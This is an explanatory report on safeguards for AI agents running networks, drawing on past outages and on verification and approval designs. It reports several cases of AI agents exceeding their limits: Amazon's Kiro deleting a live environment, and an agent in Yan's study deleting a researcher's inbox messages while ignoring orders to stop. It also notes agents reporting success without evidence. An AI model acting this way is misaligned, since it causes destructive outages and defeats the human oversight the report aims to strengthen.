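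1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. It was, so A began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied one of them.
3. A was still relying on its original check, and overwrote B's plan for the main database address with its own, much older one.
4. B cleaned up by deleting old plans, including the one that A had just put into force. This left the address record empty.

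No Enactor could now apply another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand. Engineers identified DNS as the source of the problem after 50 minutes and restored the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

The disruption lasted another 12 hours because other automated systems had fallen behind. One of them tracks the physical servers that host customers' machines. When the database returned, this system had so many servers to re-register that attempts expired before they finished. Engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

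Another automated system then began to remove working equipment. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, rely on health checks to find broken machines. Newly launched servers had not yet received their network settings, so they failed the checks although nothing was wrong with them. A failed check, like the count of zero phones, was therefore not enough to establish that equipment was broken. The automation took capacity out of service, put it back when the next check succeeded, and took it out again. This extra activity slowed the health checks and led to more removals. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36, which brought the healthy equipment back into service.

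AWS's support site shut out legitimate customers for almost three hours because the system that holds account information returned invalid data. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system if requests to it failed, but the system was still responding, so the site kept using it. A rule that responds only to missing telemetry would likewise miss telemetry that is wrong.

AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. That limit resembles Nokia's caps on scope and rate.

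### Two blackouts

Power grids provide better evidence about delay, because engineers can calculate what an earlier action would have achieved. The US-Canadian task force on the blackout of 14 August 2003 found that alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at 14:14. The operators did not know this and took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major power lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Staff at neighbouring organisations phoned to report signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators saw nothing on their screens to confirm them.

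At 16:05 a protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a short circuit, cut off another major line. That line had no short circuit, but its heavy load and low voltage gave the relay readings similar to those of one. The failure spread through the north-eastern United States and Ontario within minutes, and about 50 million people lost power.

The task force's simulations indicated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05 could have prevented the wider collapse, which cut off 61,800 megawatts. If both cuts had lasted equally long, and the smaller one was certain to work, it would have been worth making whenever the chance of a collapse exceeded 1,500 / 61,800, or about 2.4%. Knowing about the three lost lines would have given operators good reason to put the chance above that, but without alarms they didn't know they had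 a decision to make.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 happened too quickly for people to decide what to do. Voltage on the grid rose too high, and generators disconnected to protect themselves. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. According to the expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, about half a minute passed between the first large loss of generation and the collapse of both countries' mainland grids.

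Only automatic systems could act in that time, with mixed results. Protection equipment disconnected the lines between Spain and France, and the rest of the European grid stayed up. Automatic load shedding also worked as designed, cutting off customers in stages, but it did not stop the Iberian grid from collapsing. It was meant for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. Cutting off customers also tends to raise the voltage, which was already too high.

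The panel's findings also show that a measurement at one point may not reveal a danger nearby. Just before the collapse, voltages on the main 400-kilovolt grid were within their permitted range. Near Granada, however, a transformer connecting several power plants to that grid disconnected because the voltage on its lower-voltage side was too high. A controller that measured only the main grid's voltage would not have detected the cause of the first large loss of generation.

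The blackout supports automatic action when a response is needed within seconds, provided engineers have tested that action against the right fault. The protection that worked at the French border followed fixed settings, so the blackout does not support letting an AI system improvise a response.

### Outages in which an AI agent made the change

There is much less public evidence about AI agents. The best-known case concerns Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service in December 2025. Engineers had let the agent make changes to a system, and it deleted and recreated the environment in which the system ran.

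Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. It also said the interruption affected only a service for tracking cloud spending, in one region. According to Amazon, Kiro requests authorisation by default, and the company has since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

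The two accounts are compatible. An agent may have chosen a destructive repair, and badly set permissions may have allowed it. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, but this also supports fixed limits on agents. An agent that searches for any route to its goal might delete a live environment to fix a fault in it, which an engineer with excessive permissions may never think of doing. One incident isn't enough to tell how often agents do this.

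In its account of the separate October 2025 failure, AWS attributes the outage to a flaw in ordinary automation and does not mention an AI agent.

In November 2026, systems at Microsoft, Apple and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, were among those that failed within days of one another. Nandlall (2026), in *Eight outages in six days*, considers whether the cause was a coordinated attack, faster software changes or a weakness that people had overlooked for years. Even if faster software changes were the cause, that would not show that an AI system had made or approved any of them, so these outages are not evidence for or against AI control of networks.

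### What would have stopped them

People or ordinary automation made the changes at Rogers, Optus and AWS. The table shows how the main safeguards would have applied to each failure if an AI agent had made the change instead, and includes the Kiro and Ohio cases for comparison.

| Outage | Fixed prohibition on the agent | Human approval | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, 2022 | Yes, a ban on changing route filters | Possibly, but the low rating removed the senior approval | Yes, a limit on routes in the core routers |
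| Optus, 2025 | Only if it barred locking a gateway before diverting its traffic | No; three reviewers missed the error | A regional test call would have cut it short |
| AWS, October 2025 | Yes, a ban on deleting the plan in force | Very unlikely | Probably, a second check just before the overwrite |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Yes, no permission to delete live environments | Probably, if a second engineer had reviewed the deletion | Unclear |
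| Ohio, 2003 | No; the main failure was inaction | No | Possibly, neighbours' readings |

Prohibitions do well in this table partly because anyone can write the right rule after an outage. Smith and Pai's ban on changing route filters is an exception, since this general rule would have kept an agent from making the Rogers change. Nothing on their list clearly covers a gateway that carries emergency calls. Their ban on repairs with several dependent steps might have stopped an agent from attempting the Optus work, but only if the agent knew that diverting traffic was one of the steps.

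The Rogers case also shows that a ban on changing management interfaces, the usual protection for the management plane, would not have kept engineers connected. Nobody at Rogers changed the settings that controlled engineers' access. They lost access because it depended on the network they were changing. Xona Partners recommend that operators physically and logically separate the management network from the data network, and give critical sites a backup link from another company. Rogers has since done both.

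Human approval did poorly in these cases, though inquiries leave out the changes that approvers stopped. The cases do show that an approval process can depend on earlier classifications that nobody rechecks. At Rogers, an algorithm removed the need for senior approval. At Optus, the inventory listed the firewall as low risk and Nokia classified the work as having "no impact", so the work skipped a deeper engineering review and the senior change board. Sharma's scoring scheme has the same weakness when the inventory is wrong.

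Xona Partners write that a limit on the core routers could have prevented the Rogers failure even after the filter was deleted, and Rogers has since added one. Limits in the equipment apply whether an engineer, a script or an AI agent makes the change, and they work without anyone first diagnosing the fault. But they can't detect a silent failure like the one at Optus. Detecting that kind of failure required new telemetry, and Optus now makes about 2,000 test calls to Triple Zero each day, spread across small regions, according to TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week*.

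### How much time an approval would have cost

Nokia's and Ericsson's case against approving individual actions rests partly on delay. In the longest outages, most of the delay came from finding the fault or from its after-effects:

| Outage | Time to find the fault | Time to repair it after that |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers | About 14 hours | About 12 hours, in stages |
| Optus | About 13 hours | Less than 1 hour |
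| AWS, the database records | 50 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| Ohio, 2003 | Not found before the collapse, almost 2 hours after the alarms failed | Not applicable |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | No time for people to act | Not applicable |

A ten-minute approval for one repair would have lengthened the Rogers outage by about 0.6%, the Optus outage by about 1.2%, and the time AWS went without database records by about 6%. These delays are small compared with the harm a second wrong change could do, especially while engineers are still guessing at the cause. Twenty separate approvals of ten minutes each would have delayed the AWS repair by more than the length of the original outage, so an approver would have to judge a whole repair plan at once.

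An AI system could save far more time by finding the fault than by skipping human approval. At Optus, software that compared the alerts, the rising call failures and the customers' complaints might have raised the alarm hours earlier, and it would not have needed permission to change anything. At Rogers, a diagnostic system would have needed its own connection to the routers, or it would have been cut off along with the engineers.

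## Whether checks across layers can make up for missing telemetry

On the morning of the Optus outage, the company's engineers were watching telemetry that showed only a national total of emergency calls, while five customers and an ambulance service knew that calls were failing. Cross-layer verification deliberately collects evidence from elsewhere, by checking an action against a layer or domain other than the one it came from. Where this works, an operator can allow an action that it would otherwise have to forbid or send to a person for authorisation.

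### One change, checked at each layer

Suppose an agent in the transport network finds that a fibre link between two towns produces errors. It proposes to shut the link down and let the traffic take a longer route. A full set of checks would go like this:

1. A configuration analyser works out from the routers' settings whether every mast could still reach the core without the link.
2. A simulated copy of the network estimates whether the longer route can carry the extra traffic.
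3. Just before the change, software collects new readings from other layers, such as the light level on the longer route's fibres and the load on the masts that depend on it.
4. The agent moves a small share of the traffic first, and shuts the link only if that goes well.
5. Afterwards, software measures both ends of the longer route and places test calls from the masts. If a result is bad or missing, the agent restores the link.

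| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration analysis | Whether the settings give traffic a path | Whether the fibre works, or how busy it is |
| Simulated copy | The likely effect on load and delay | Anything missing from its input data; whether the action is allowable now |
| Measurements before | Present conditions at the measured points | What the action will do |
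| Measurements after | What the action did at the measured points | Harm in time to prevent it |

### Configuration analysis

Many engineers use a program called Batfish for the first step. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) explains that Batfish first translates all the routers' configuration files into a common format. It then calculates the forwarding tables those routers would build, given a list of which links are up and which routes neighbouring networks announce. Finally, it searches all possible packets for any that break a rule, such as "web traffic from A must reach B", and gives an example. For a data-centre network with 2,735 devices and nearly 16 million routes, the whole analysis, including 100 such searches, takes about five minutes.

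Batfish needs no traffic measurements, so it still works when monitoring has failed. It also covers routers that an agent on a single device can't observe. One engineer who was planning to change how a network connected to its provider expected to alter two routers, but repeated tests in Batfish showed that ten needed changes. The same kind of analysis would probably have revealed the Rogers error if someone had thought to check how many routes the core routers would receive.

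Batfish takes the state of each link as an input, however, so it can't fill that gap. In the earlier case of a stuck router session whose backup can't be observed, Batfish could check whether the settings provide a backup path, but not whether the fibre along it is broken.

The model may also differ from real routers. Brown and colleagues found that the differences came mostly from behaviour that manufacturers never documented, such as what a router does with incoming routes when its settings refer to an undefined filter. They now test such cases against real router software, which has reduced the errors but does not guarantee that the model is accurate. The configuration files can also be out of date, because engineers in most networks make some changes outside the normal process.

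### Simulated copies of the network

A digital twin also models traffic and timing. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin, built by engineers from Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom, that combines Batfish with traffic simulation. Language-model agents read the description of a planned change, choose the relevant tests and run them on the twin, but a person still approves the deployment.

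The tests covered eight kinds of change, each in a correct and a faulty version. Aether blocked 94% of the faulty versions overall, but only 60% in a maintenance job where the backup path contained an error. This scenario was the closest to incomplete observability, because a fault in a backup path may cause no symptoms until traffic is switched to it.

Only 64% of the changes that Aether blocked were faulty. Since the test used equal numbers of good and faulty changes, Aether must also have blocked more than half of the good ones. Some of these false alarms arose because a test required data that the twin did not hold. Blocking a change when data is missing is safer than allowing it, but so many false alarms would soon wear out the engineers who review the results.

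Aether did better on two past incidents at a large internet provider, which the researchers recreated on a 25-router laboratory copy of its network. It caught both in every run, in about seven minutes. In one incident, core routers had split traffic between two paths and a router on one path discarded its share, so an ordinary connection test would have passed half the time. Aether's agents used the purpose of the change to check for the specific routes that should have appeared or disappeared.

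The main weakness of a digital twin is that it gets its data from the network it copies. It can reveal consequences nobody had worked out, but it can't supply missing measurements. If a broken cell with forty stranded phones reports zero phones, the twin will also show zero and predict that putting the cell to sleep harms nobody.

A digital twin's data also goes out of date. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) warns that delay and drift between the twin and the live network can make predictions inaccurate. *Embodied AI in 6G Networks* (2026) proposes that every update should carry its time and an estimate of its uncertainty. Before acting, an agent would check both against limits for that type of action, and discard the twin's prediction if the update was too old or too uncertain. A decision to move calls off a cell needs more recent data than next month's capacity plan, which can use yesterday's.

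Operators can measure how closely a digital twin matches the network. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) recommends running the same test on the network and the twin at the same time, then comparing the spread of results. Before the test, engineers set the acceptable error and the rules for discarding failed runs, so they can't adjust either to get a pass.

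Even an accurate twin can't replace a gate. The twin may correctly predict that neighbouring cells can carry a cell's users if that cell is switched off, but the fire service may have asked the operator to keep it on that night. The gate has to enforce that request separately.

### Measurements just before and just after

Language models often fail to notice that the evidence for a proposal has become unusable. *WirelessOpsAgent* checks the format, unit, source and age of every reading that a proposal depends on, and whether the reading agrees with others. It treats a calculated value as being as old as its oldest input. The software waits if a reading is too old, queries the source again if it is briefly unavailable, and refers the case to an operator if trusted sources disagree.

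In 400 test cases, a fault in the data should have stopped the action. Three language models still proposed to act in 86 to 92% of them, and the check stopped every proposal. In another 200 cases, acting was right, and the software chose to act in at least 96%. Its plans were complete and free of violations in only 48 to 73% of those cases, partly because the scoring wrongly counted some harmless disagreements between readings as conflicts. The faults were artificial, and the software accepts the labels on its data without checking them, so an old reading with a false time stamp would pass.

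Measurements after a change catch problems that earlier checks missed. Bilal and colleagues note that a change may be correct once complete but unsafe while under way, for instance if a router drops an old path before the new one is ready. They recommend a small trial before the full change. They also want tests of an agent to specify the limits, the telemetry that would reveal a breach, the rollback, and the time allowed for the rollback. Malik describes a system that saves the old configuration before the change and restores it automatically if the check afterwards fails.

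Rollback works only if the telemetry survives the change, or if its absence is treated as a failure. For example, some routers can restore their old settings automatically unless someone confirms the new ones within a few minutes. If an engineer's change locks everyone out, nobody can confirm it, so the router undoes it.

### How EvidenceNet decides that a job is complete

When several agents each control part of a network, one may report success because its own router accepted a command, even though a distant router never received the new route. Declaring the job complete may then cause further harm if the next step is to move customers to the new route or remove the old one.

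*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) describes EvidenceNet, a system built to make this decision. People first write a completion contract, which lists every observation needed to establish the intended result. Each item specifies a router, an exact query, a test that the answer must pass, and how recent the answer must be. For example, if routers A and B should exchange routes, the contract requires A to list B as a neighbour and B to list A.

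After the change, trusted software sends these queries. A component called the evidence broker records each answer along with the request, the router, the command, the time and a digital fingerprint of the full output. It also records the network's epoch, a counter that rises whenever a configuration command succeeds anywhere in the network. The AI agents cannot write or edit these records.

A gate then decides whether the file of evidence *D* is good enough:

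*A*(*D*) = *C* ∧ *X* ∧ *V* ∧ ⋀<sub>*o*</sub> (*B*<sub>*o*</sub> ∧ *F*<sub>*o*</sub> ∧ *Q*<sub>*o*</sub> ∧ *S*<sub>*o*</sub>)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the part in brackets must hold for every item *o* in the contract.

| Condition | True if | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | Every item has a usable record | Fixed rule |
| *X* | Readings that ought to match do match | Fixed rule |
| *B* | The record fits the request, router, command and output that the broker logged | Fixed rule |
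| *F* | The epoch has not changed since the reading | Fixed rule |
| *Q* | The answer passes the item's own test | Fixed rule |
| *S* | An AI verifier finds that the record supports the item | Language model |
| *V* | The AI verifier recommends completion | Language model |

The gate fails closed, so one missing or outdated record blocks completion. The verifier can also block completion but cannot overrule a fixed rule. EvidenceNet runs the gate again immediately before declaring the job complete. The lack of such a second check contributed to the AWS failure of October 2025.

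### What the EvidenceNet tests found

The researchers recorded 45 attempts by agents to carry out three routing tasks and replayed the commands on fresh laboratory networks. A separate evaluator, hidden from the agents, found that 32 attempts had reached the intended state and 13 had not. EvidenceNet's verdicts matched the evaluator's in all 45 cases. A baseline that used only the agents' commands and their immediate results accepted none of the attempts, so it also rejected the 32 successful ones.

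The baseline is easy to outperform because it had no measurements from after the change. The comparison shows that such measurements are necessary, but not that EvidenceNet is better than another system that collects them. The sample is also small. Thirteen correct rejections are compatible with a gate that wrongly accepts up to about 21% of failures.

The next test covered where and when the evidence was collected. The researchers gave the gate 27 files whose contents looked satisfactory but included a reading from the wrong router, a substituted record, or readings from before a fault. A judge that read only the content accepted all 27, while EvidenceNet's fixed rules rejected them all. In 18 cases the network was working, so the content judge reached the right verdict from invalid evidence. In the nine cases with outdated readings, it declared a broken network complete.

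The AI verifier contributed nothing to that result, because the fixed rules gave identical decisions without it. A further test gave it a better chance to help. The researchers altered 24 files in ways that the gate's rules did not cover:

- a snapshot that was out of date;
- output from a command that the contract did not list;
- a reading that a later one contradicted;
- a monitoring summary presented as a router's own output.

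Two verifiers, using GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, each judged every file three times and accepted all 24 every time. A small rule-based checker rejected all 24, but the researchers had written it for exactly these four defects, so its perfect score is little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones. The verifiers' failure is more informative, because they were wrong every time despite agreeing with each other and with their own earlier answers. Larger models might do better, but once engineers can describe a defect exactly, a rule is cheaper and easier to test.

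EvidenceNet can also use a failed check to guide one round of repairs. The tests introduced three kinds of fault, each on a single router, and ran each three times with repair and three times without. All nine runs without repair failed, and all nine with repair succeeded. But every repair sent commands to all three routers when only one was faulty. Some of those commands may have just repeated existing settings. Still, Smith and Pai's rule of one target per action would have blocked repairs like these, and on a live network the two healthy routers might have been carrying customers' traffic.

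These results come from six small laboratory tasks with one router in each agent's domain. EvidenceNet assumes the routers' reports are truthful and nobody has compromised the broker or the gate. It collects readings one after another, so they do not all describe the same moment. It waits a fixed time for routes to settle but does not confirm that they have. It also misses changes made outside its own interfaces.

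Most importantly, EvidenceNet runs after a change, to test whether the job is complete. At Rogers it would not have marked the filter deletion complete while the core routers ran out of memory. At Optus it might have saved many hours, but only if the contract had required a test emergency call from each region, and whoever writes a contract can forget such a requirement.

### Sound decisions that clash

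In EvidenceNet, every successful configuration command makes all earlier evidence stale. This rule is safe for three routers. Verizon's scripts make about two changes a second, so evidence there would last about half a second on average, and few jobs could count as complete. Zhang, Huang and Qiu suggest recording which changes can affect which readings, but have not tested this.

Belter and Głąbowski want to do something similar for decisions. They are concerned that several control loops can each be sound but still do harm together. In their example, three controllers share a radio network. One saves energy, one predicts traffic and prepares capacity, and one protects service quality.

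When traffic is low, the energy controller decides to switch off carrier X, a block of radio capacity. The decision rests on three assumptions: demand will stay below a threshold, the remaining capacity will be enough, and no other controller needs the carrier. A check confirms all three, and the decision is approved. Before it takes effect, the traffic controller forecasts a surge and requests more capacity. The assumptions behind the approval no longer hold, even though the energy controller made no mistake.

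Belter and Głąbowski therefore attach conditions to every decision, which they write as *d* = (*a*, *α*, *δ*), where *a* is the action, *α* the assumptions behind it, and *δ* the resources and other controllers it depends on. The decision is valid at time *t* only if the network's state still satisfies *α* and the dependencies in *δ* have not changed beyond acceptable limits. A decision that is valid at 02:00 can be invalid by 02:05. An engineer's approval can expire in the same way if the engineer approves a change in the afternoon and a machine carries it out at night.

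This would catch the case of two cells that cover one village, which Sharma's conflict check misses. If "the other cell is awake" is among the assumptions, the second cell's permission lapses as soon as the first goes to sleep. It would also help with Nokia's example, in which one reroute in the transport network leads to another. Each domain's decision would depend on the others' settings, so if one domain changed its settings, the others would have to be checked again before they acted.

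Because a neural network does not come with a list of its assumptions, Belter and Głąbowski would assemble one from the operator's rules, the conditions at the time of the decision, partial explanations of the model, and a record of when similar decisions went well or badly. If the list is incomplete, a decision stays valid only while the conditions observed at the time remain the same. But software can't confirm that a condition still holds when the telemetry for it is missing. For any action that could do serious harm, an assumption that nobody can recheck should count as expired.

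When a decision lapses or two decisions conflict, the proposed software can modify, delay or reject an action, or undo one that has already run. In the example, it lowers the carrier's power without switching it off, because service continuity takes priority over saving energy.

The checks also take time, and must fit within the loop along with decision and execution. A 100-millisecond loop that needs 60 milliseconds to decide and 20 to execute leaves 20 for checking. The number of pairs of loops that could clash grows quickly, from 45 among 10 loops to 4,950 among 100. Belter and Głąbowski would check only loops that share a dependency, and run slower analysis in the background.

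If time runs out, their software rejects the lower-priority action and lets the higher-priority one proceed. They call this conservative, but it fails open for the action that proceeds. *Embodied AI in 6G Networks*, which is mainly about robots and vehicles, is stricter. If the agents do not agree by the deadline, each moves to a low-risk state prepared in advance, such as braking or hovering. In a radio network, the nearest equivalent would often be to keep every carrier on.

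Belter and Głąbowski present a design and a formal model but no experiment. Nobody yet knows how complete their lists of assumptions would be, or how often the software would block harmless actions.

### A simple controller in reserve

Their proposal draws on Simplex, an older design from industrial control. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, worked on software that would stay dependable while engineers upgraded it. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides based on Lui Sha's, describes a design that pairs a complex, less reliable controller with a simple one that performs worse but is highly reliable. Switching software checks for danger and hands control to the simple controller when necessary.

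With this design, engineers do not have to prove the complex controller safe. They need only verify the simple controller and the switch, which may be short enough to test thoroughly. For example, an AI system could choose which cells to switch off at night, while the simple controller could only wake every cell in a district. Waking them all would restore coverage but waste electricity.

The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent harm. If waking a district takes two minutes, a switch that waits until the remaining cells are full acts two minutes too late. The switch also needs a reading that reveals the danger, because if it uses the same count of zero phones as the AI system, it will leave a broken cell asleep.

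Simplex is harder to apply where no simple action is safe. For example, when a router has two failing links, keeping either one may lose traffic. Control loops in a network also affect one another, so a fallback that is safe for one controller may overload equipment managed by another. *Agentic AI-RAN* suggests using a digital twin to prepare fallbacks for rare events, such as a sudden crowd or several cells failing together. The fast controller could then switch to a tested response instead of working out a new one during the event.

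### A gate, a measurement and a fallback in one system

Nguyen and colleagues built and tested a combination of these ideas. Their system manages a zone where researchers can test radio equipment under a special licence, as long as they do not disturb protected users. In this test, the protected user was the emulated satellite ground station. The team deliberately switched a 5G experiment to full power and bandwidth. A converter in the equipment flipped the experiment's frequencies, so the unwanted signal landed in the satellite's band.

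The system has two ways to respond. On the slow path, AI agents suggest remedies, ordinary software picks the least disruptive one that meets the target, and the gate described earlier calculates whether that remedy would stay within the fixed limit. The fast path, called the reflex, uses no language model. Every 100 milliseconds it compares the latest interference estimate with the limit. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the reflex blocks one part of the channel, which the slow path's software selected before the experiment began.

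In all ten trials, the slow path detected and fixed the violation while the experiment kept running. In the trial that Nguyen and colleagues describe in detail, interference fell from 6.75 times the limit to about half the limit. The experiment kept 76% of its data capacity, whereas a simpler system would have shut it down. The slow path took a median of 74 seconds, which is far too long to protect a satellite link by itself. The reflex reached a decision in 0.14 milliseconds. Its full response time was not measured; the design target was 200 milliseconds, and the actual time depends on how fast the sensor delivers readings.

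The measurement after each repair was new, but it came from the same spectrum analyser that had detected the violation and supplied the data for the gate's calculation. Measured interference after the repair was 3 decibels below the limit, so if the analyser read more than about 3 decibels too low, the true level would still exceed the limit, but the repair would pass both the gate and the final check. A second analyser would catch that error. Ten trials without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

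### When a check is independent enough to count

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of dangerous states. If their misses are independent, both checks miss only 1% of these states. But if half of the first check's misses have a cause that makes the second check miss too, and the second check misses 10% of the rest, both miss 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 5.5%. The second check then catches only 45% of the states that the first misses, while an operator who assumed independence would expect it to catch 90%.

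A check therefore counts only if the dangerous state would change its result. The probe, for instance, must keep working when the backup path fails. Engineers can test for this by tracing where each result comes from. Two checks share a weakness if they use the same sensor, inventory, power supply or management link. Sharma's validators, however different, share one if they read the same inventory. Checks that use the same kind of model may also share a weakness. *TwinCheck* (2026), a study of software that repairs agents' actions, warns that an agent and a verifier from one model family may make correlated errors, and that its repairs do not authorise an agent to take consequential actions alone.

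Checks that are only partly independent are still useful if engineers know which part is shared. Batfish has two separate programs for tracing packets, and its developers compare the programs' results to find bugs. If both programs start from the same misreading of a router's settings, they will produce the same wrong result.

When a reading was taken matters as much as where it came from. A check should use readings taken after the last change that could affect them, and software should confirm this immediately before the action. The agent that proposed the action must not be able to write or select the evidence. Engineers should test the check by deliberately creating the dangerous state, including faults that cut off telemetry.

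| Proposed action | Check | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Put a cell that reports zero phones to sleep | A digital twin fed by that cell's counters | No, it copies the zero |
| The same | A test phone in the area that tries to connect through the cell | Yes, a broken cell would fail the test |
| Reset a router session with the backup out of sight | Configuration analysis | Only against wrong settings, not a cut fibre |
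| The same | A second language model that reads the same logs | No |
| Declare a new route complete | Fresh readings from every router that should have it | Yes, if the routers report honestly |

Cross-layer checks can make up for missing telemetry when the hidden fault has an effect that another layer measures. For example, a test call can detect a fault that makes emergency calls fail in one region. If nothing measures the effect, more analysis of the existing data won't help, and the operator needs to add a sensor or restrict the action.

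A check before the action can justify letting an AI system proceed alone, but a check afterwards can do so only if the harm develops slowly enough for a rollback and the rollback works without the equipment that the action might break. A change to the management plane often doesn't meet these conditions, because a single mistake can cut off both the evidence of the problem and the access engineers need to respond.

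## Whether human approvers catch errors in time

Where no independent check exists, an operator can still have a person approve the change. This works only if that person notices any errors in it before the network's state changes. Whether they notice, and how quickly, depends partly on how the operator designs the approval step.

### One routing change from start to finish

Suppose an operator has two links to the rest of the internet, each able to carry 10 gigabits per second. The link to provider A carries 9.5 and the link to provider B carries 4. An AI agent proposes to change the routing policy on one router so that traffic to a popular video service, about 3 gigabits per second, leaves through B. Smith and Pai would reserve this change for an engineer. With human authorisation, it could go like this:

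1. At 14:00 the agent submits the change. Software freezes the exact text and computes a digital fingerprint of it, so any later edit counts as a new request.
2. A gate compares the frozen text with the operator's prohibitions. If the agent had also deleted a route filter, as engineers did at Rogers, the gate would reject the request before anyone saw it.
3. An engineer responsible for routing sees the old and new lines side by side, the predicted loads (6.5 gigabits per second on A and 7 on B), and the source and age of each reading. A separate list shows what is not visible. The operator can't measure congestion inside B's network, and one port on the router has not reported since 13:40.
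4. The engineer approves. The approval covers only that fingerprint, on that router, with its current configuration, while B's link carries less than 5 gigabits per second. It expires at 14:30.
5. At 14:20, just before execution, software reads the configuration and B's load again. If either no longer fits, the approval lapses.
6. Software outside the agent's control makes the change provisionally and starts a ten-minute timer on the router.
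7. The same software then measures both links and tests connections to the video service from several towns. If every result is good, it confirms the change. If any result is bad or missing, it sends nothing, and the router restores the old policy when the timer runs out.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends tying the review to the exact action in this way. It also recommends restating the user's original request and showing the combined effect of several actions, because a harmless-looking step can complete something the user had forbidden. Three separately approved changes might each move some traffic from A to B until A carries none, although the operator wanted to keep two providers in use. The engineer in step 3 should therefore also see the day's earlier changes.

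### The timer on the router

Step 6 uses confirmed commit, the function that lets a router undo a change that has locked everyone out. It is part of NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network equipment that the IETF published as RFC 6241. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013) quotes the requirements that the device reverse the change if no confirmation arrives before the deadline, and that it restore the earlier configuration if it reboots before then. Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* gives the default deadline on the company's routers as 600 seconds.

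Confirmed commit can reverse a change without anyone understanding the fault it caused. Rogers needed about 14 hours to trace its outage to the deleted filter. If the deletion had been made using confirmed commit, the routers would have restored the filter after ten minutes unless somebody confirmed the change. The core routers might still have needed a restart, but engineers would not have had to work out which of the night's changes to reverse.

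The timer has to run for longer than the slowest serious harm takes to appear. Rogers' core took up to 15 minutes to stop carrying traffic, so a test after five minutes might have passed and led someone to confirm the change. The timer also restores only one device's settings and doesn't reconnect dropped calls. If a change covers several routers whose timers end at different moments, the network may briefly run part of the old policy and part of the new one.

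### Approving a stage instead of each step

Many jobs take dozens of commands, and an approver cannot judge one command without knowing the ones before it. Wu suggests putting people at quality gates, which are checkpoints between the stages of a job. A quality gate tests whether the work so far is good enough for the next stage to begin, whereas guardrails enforce policy at fixed boundaries. At each gate, the approver sees a complete plan and risk assessment and has one specific decision to make. For a router upgrade, an operator might put one gate between the plan and a trial on a single router, and another before the upgrade reaches the remaining routers.

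The software for human approval is immature. According to Wu, developers have to build quality gates from the parts of whichever agent framework they use, and a gate built in one framework doesn't work in another. A pause for approval also doesn't reach any central control system, so a job could wait in a queue that nobody is watching.

Approval also needs enforcement. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Zhang and colleagues list the separation of proposing from committing among operators' requirements, and Çela wants recommendation and execution in separate layers. The agent's login should therefore have no permission to change the router, and the software that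 does have permission should accept only changes with a valid approval.

### Two approvers, or none

A rollback timer doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as deleting the last backup of a subscriber database, so an operator may want two people to approve them. The second approver helps less if both see the same screen, because they tend to miss the same things, and may look less closely after seeing the first one's signature. At Optus, three reviewers missed the same error. The second approver should decide before seeing the first decision, and preferably from different evidence.

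If nobody answers, the request should expire and go to another person with the authority to decide. Silence should never count as consent. Doing nothing may still be the wrong result when a fault is getting worse, so the operator should approve a fallback together with the plan, for example "if no one answers within ten minutes, return the traffic to A". *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an Anthropic design in which a coding agent stops and turns to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running where it can't reach anyone, the software ends the process. That is acceptable for most programming jobs, but an agent that stops halfway through moving traffic may leave the network worse off.

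### How much time an approver has

| Time before someone or something must act | What a person can authorise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Limits and a fallback, in advance | A radio controller may reduce power only within set bounds |
| Seconds to a few minutes | A specific fallback, in advance | Wake every cell in a district if calls start to fail |
| A quarter of an hour or more | A single change, if an approver is on duty | New thresholds for putting cells to sleep |
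| Hours or days | A plan, stage by stage | An upgrade of the core |

When a control loop runs within a second, a person can only approve its actions in advance. The interference test by Nguyen and colleagues shows how this could work. Their fast controller could block only one part of the radio channel, which the slower software had selected before the experiment began, so a person could have reviewed that choice without time pressure.

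Requests can pile up even where there seems to be enough time to review them. Suppose one engineer needs ten minutes per request on average. In the standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and widely varying reading times, if three requests arrive per hour, the average wait before the engineer opens one is about 10 minutes. At five per hour, the average wait is about 50 minutes, although the engineer is still free for a sixth of the time. Faults make the waits longer because they tend to produce many requests at once.

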